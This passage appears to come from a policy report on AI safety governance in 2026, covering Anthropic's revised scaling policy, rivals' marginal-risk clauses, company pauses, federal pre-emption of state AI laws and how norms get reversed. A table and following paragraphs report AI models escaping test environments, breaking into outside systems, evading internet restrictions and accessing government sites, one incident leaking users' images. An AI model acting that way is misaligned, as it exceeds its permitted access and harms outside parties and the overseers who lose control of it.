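### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and even a long laboratory trial gave unclear results. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but hardly anyone was persuaded, because it was unclear whether the models had crossed one.

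This is a good reason to stop relying on thresholds to persuade others, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because Anthropic's own precautions had worked despite the uncertainty.

A better argument is that some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later models may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it reached that level might have to stop for good. Anthropic says it could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

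Anthropic also argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet. The argument depends on how much good Anthropic does by being a leading developer. That is hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has an interest in believing it does a lot.

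Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that pulls other companies towards safer practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this is enough. Anthropic also builds more powerful models to stay near the front, which thezvi argues pushes its rivals to go faster. If even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate, its approach speeds up the race without solving the safety problem.

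GovAI is more sympathetic. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow, and it values the new risk reports, although they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Its main worry is that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The model partly supports this worry, because Anthropic published the first framework and many people probably thought its k was close to 0.

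California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but it didn't prevent the change because Anthropic meets the law's requirements in a separate compliance document. A company can therefore withdraw an ambitious voluntary promise without changing the modest one that the state enforces.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

Other companies had similar clauses before February 2026. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind describes its framework as effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI takes rivals into account by considering marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what other models already make possible.

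Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, which could lower its safeguards, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's general statement, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

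A company can reasonably consider the marginal risk of its own model, but when every company does this, the whole industry can get stuck without safeguards. Suppose the first unprotected model creates a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each further one adds 0.1 percentage points. Five unprotected models then create a 2.4% chance. Any one company that restored its safeguards would reduce this by only 0.1 points, so none has much reason to go first, even though all five together could remove the whole 2.4%.

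Version 3.0 makes it harder for Anthropic to use this argument quietly. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to proceed, its report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

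To apply clauses like these, developers also need some way to see what rivals are doing. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and not pass it until they could monitor their models better. He suggested perplexity as one measure, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4.

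Those scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them or compare them directly with a rival's scores on other data. Perplexity also doesn't capture abilities that developers add after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledged these problems and wanted to combine several measures. Until developers agree on such a measure, each has to guess whether its rivals have stayed within the limit.

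### The pauses of 2026

After February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, mostly after their models had attacked outside systems. Someone who had read only the policies might have expected pauses to become less frequent.

| Company and month | What had happened | What it stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A model escaped its test environment, and agents broke into Hugging Face | Some frontier training |
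| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests | Some outside cyber tests and higher-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got around internet restrictions, and agents accessed government websites without permission | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | General release of new advanced models, and the start of pre-training for the next one |

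Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources into safety in August. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes one of the incidents behind the September pause. An agent working on a search task reached a public chatbot service through a gap in its restrictions, and some users' images leaked.

None of these pauses depended on the lead or the rivals' safety measures mentioned in version 3.0. In April Anthropic had added that it remained free to pause for other reasons. The wording was slightly stronger by July, and the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases its commitments don't cover. Anthropic did pause, although this wording doesn't promise that it will.

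OpenAI's conduct also looks firmer than its framework. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In the model, a firm with a low k behaves this way. But OpenAI may also have been unable to continue safely until it fixed its test environments, in which case its rivals' actions hardly mattered.

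The pauses were limited. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that neither company had announced a general halt. Webtekno couldn't establish whether OpenAI's September pause was still in force.

Anthropic's November decision went further in that it was a precaution. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, gaining six weeks to reassign staff and better protect its model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, so it had new shareholders who might dislike delays.

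In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, but he thinks developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He also describes one way a practice can spread without a rule. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. thezvi worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about the practice to please Anthropic, but the pressure on the other companies could be real either way.

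### Whether pausing after an incident is becoming a norm

Three pauses after incidents, by two companies in two months, are too few to establish a de facto norm. Both companies were under intense public scrutiny and had technical problems to fix. A company might pause for either reason without believing that responsible developers should pause after an incident.

The next serious incident at another developer, such as Google, Meta or xAI, would be a better test. If that company also paused, or felt it had to explain why it didn't pause, the expectation would have spread. A pause after an incident the public didn't yet know about would be even better evidence, because publicity couldn't explain it. Evaluators working inside the companies might be able to document such cases.

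Information about incidents after which nobody paused would also help. News reports make pauses look common because pauses are newsworthy, while a company that quietly fixes a problem and carries on may get no coverage.

At present each company decides which work to stop, for how long and on what evidence to resume. A mature norm would define more clearly what triggers a pause and what ends it. For example, it could require companies to stop the affected training after any unauthorised access to an outside system, and to restart only when an independent evaluator has checked the repair. Two companies could apply that rule in the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. The framework would be an obvious place to propose such a rule.

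### Federal attempts to override state laws

A government can also try to overturn another government's norm. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws that he considered burdensome. It directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also threatened some of the states' federal broadband funding and directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many state rules.

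The order couldn't cancel SB 53 by itself. Congress can pre-empt a state law, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the authority. Otherwise the government has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. One argument is that a state burdens commerce in the rest of the country when it regulates a product sold nationwide. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's standards for pork even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs.

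Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. Illinois still passed its law after the executive order. In early December 2026 all three state laws still stood, and Congress appeared to have passed nothing to replace them.

The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 probably resulted from the same order, which called on the agency to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The frontier laws are unlikely targets for that argument, because they regulate how developers manage and report risk, not the content of models' answers.

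If Congress did override the three frontier laws, some of their norms would have other support.

| Norm | What pre-emption would remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | State duties and fines | Company habit, and the framework that signatories of the EU code write |
| Keeping its promises | Fines for breaking the framework | The EU's AI Act, and the FTC's ban on deception |
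| Yearly outside audits | Illinois's requirement from 2028 | The voluntary White House accord |
| Reporting serious incidents | State reporting duties | EU reporting duties |
| Protecting whistleblowers | California's specific protection | General employment law and company policies |

The public would probably lose more than regulators. A company that sells its models in Europe would still have to satisfy the AI Office, but much of what it sends the office is confidential. Americans would depend on the company to keep publishing its framework, and on the FTC to act if the company lied about following it.

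Contracts would survive unless the new law dealt with them too, so a bank could still insist on a system card. The December 2025 order also told officials not to propose overriding state rules on states' own use and purchase of AI, so California could keep setting conditions on the AI it buys.

If Congress blocked state AI rules, the effect on injury claims would depend on the law's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on medical devices barred many state-law claims over a device that the FDA had approved. A similarly broad AI law could stop negligence suits against developers. But the FDA had examined the device in *Riegel*, whereas Congress could block state AI rules without creating any federal examination to replace them.

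Congress could instead set minimum requirements that states may exceed. Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. According to thezvi, he regards these as a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption.

### What makes a norm easy or hard to reverse

How easily a norm can be abandoned seems to depend mostly on how many people have to agree. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with one signature, and two commissioners were enough to undo the Rytr settlement. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could propose version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its board could approve it after consulting the trust. By contrast, opponents of the state frontier laws need Congress, the courts or three separate legislatures to overturn them,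 and none of these can change the EU's rules.

A public record makes reversal more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 and kept the old text online, so anyone can compare the two. If officials changed the classified threshold in the White House's August framework, outsiders might never know. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, divides accountability into information, which lets people see what an organisation did; debate, in which a competent body can make it explain itself; and judgment, in which that body can impose consequences. Anthropic supplied the information and an explanation, but no outside body could reject the change. Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compares, although the assessment is his alone.

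A promise is also easier to drop when few people have planned around it. When Anthropic dropped its pause promise, Claude's users could carry on as before, and probably very few had chosen the model because of the promise. An insurer that had priced a policy assuming Anthropic would pause might have objected or raised its price.

Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may defend it, especially if it burdens a rival that hasn't. But this support isn't dependable, and it didn't save Colorado's 2024 AI Act.

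Outside auditors could make a rule harder to reverse, because they would notice if a company stopped following it without saying so and would have a financial interest in keeping the audits. This is still a prediction for frontier AI, since Illinois's compulsory audits haven't begun. The auditors' financial interest could also preserve audits that no longer provide much useful information.

### When a norm should go

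The features that make a good norm hard to abandon also keep a bad one in place. The 10^26 compute threshold may miss efficient models that are as dangerous as larger ones. A biological test that every new model passes can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. If a common test is expensive enough to keep new companies out, it may protect the leading developers more than the public.

One of Anthropic's earlier revisions was plausibly a useful reversal. Its first policy called for comprehensive tests every three months, and staff found that they were rushing to meet the schedule instead of improving the tests. In 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. The change was also cheaper and more convenient, so evidence that the later tests were better would be reassuring. Anthropic also disclosed that its last tests under the old rule had been three days late, which at least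 shows that the schedule was causing some difficulty.

The threshold for automated research is harder to judge. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that a model wouldn't cross it if overall AI progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may continue without leading to that. This makes sense for that purpose, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the research at Anthropic without crossing the threshold, so the company might need a lower one for that case.

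### Review dates and reasons

A review date makes an authority reconsider a rule at a fixed time. A sunset clause ends the rule unless the authority renews it. The difference matters when a legislature is divided. If the legislature has a 30% chance of passing any AI bill before the deadline, a rule with a sunset clause has at most a 30% chance of surviving. The same rule with only a review date has at least a 70% chance, because it stays in force if the legislature does nothing.

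Sunset clauses suit rules that would do more harm by becoming outdated than by lapsing. They might suit a specific test or number, but probably not a general duty to manage catastrophic risks. Legislators could give the number an expiry date and let an agency replace it, as long as the old number applied until the new one was ready. California has only a yearly review, with no expiry date and no agency power to replace the number.

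Requiring companies to explain why they depart from a norm helps other companies decide whether to change their own behavior in response. If a developer explains that it dropped a test because a better one replaced it, its rivals have no reason to think it has abandoned testing. If it says only that its policy has "evolved", they may assume that it has abandoned testing and do the same. In the five-firm example, a good explanation could keep the other firms from counting the change as an exit.

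Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists former safety goals with their original wording and target dates. One entry shows that the company aimed to improve its own search for weaknesses in its biological safeguards by January 2027 and met that goal in October 2026. An archive like this is most useful when a company misses or weakens a goal, because readers can check the company's explanation against its original promise.

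Reasons also do more good if developers publish them before the change. Anthropic released version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so critics could respond only afterwards. SB 53 lets developers publish their reasons up to 30 days after a change. If they had to publish the new text and their reasons 30 days beforehand, employees, customers and outside experts could point out mistakes while the old safeguard was still in place. An exception for emergencies would let a company strengthen a safeguard immediately, but few emergencies would require it to weaken one overnight.
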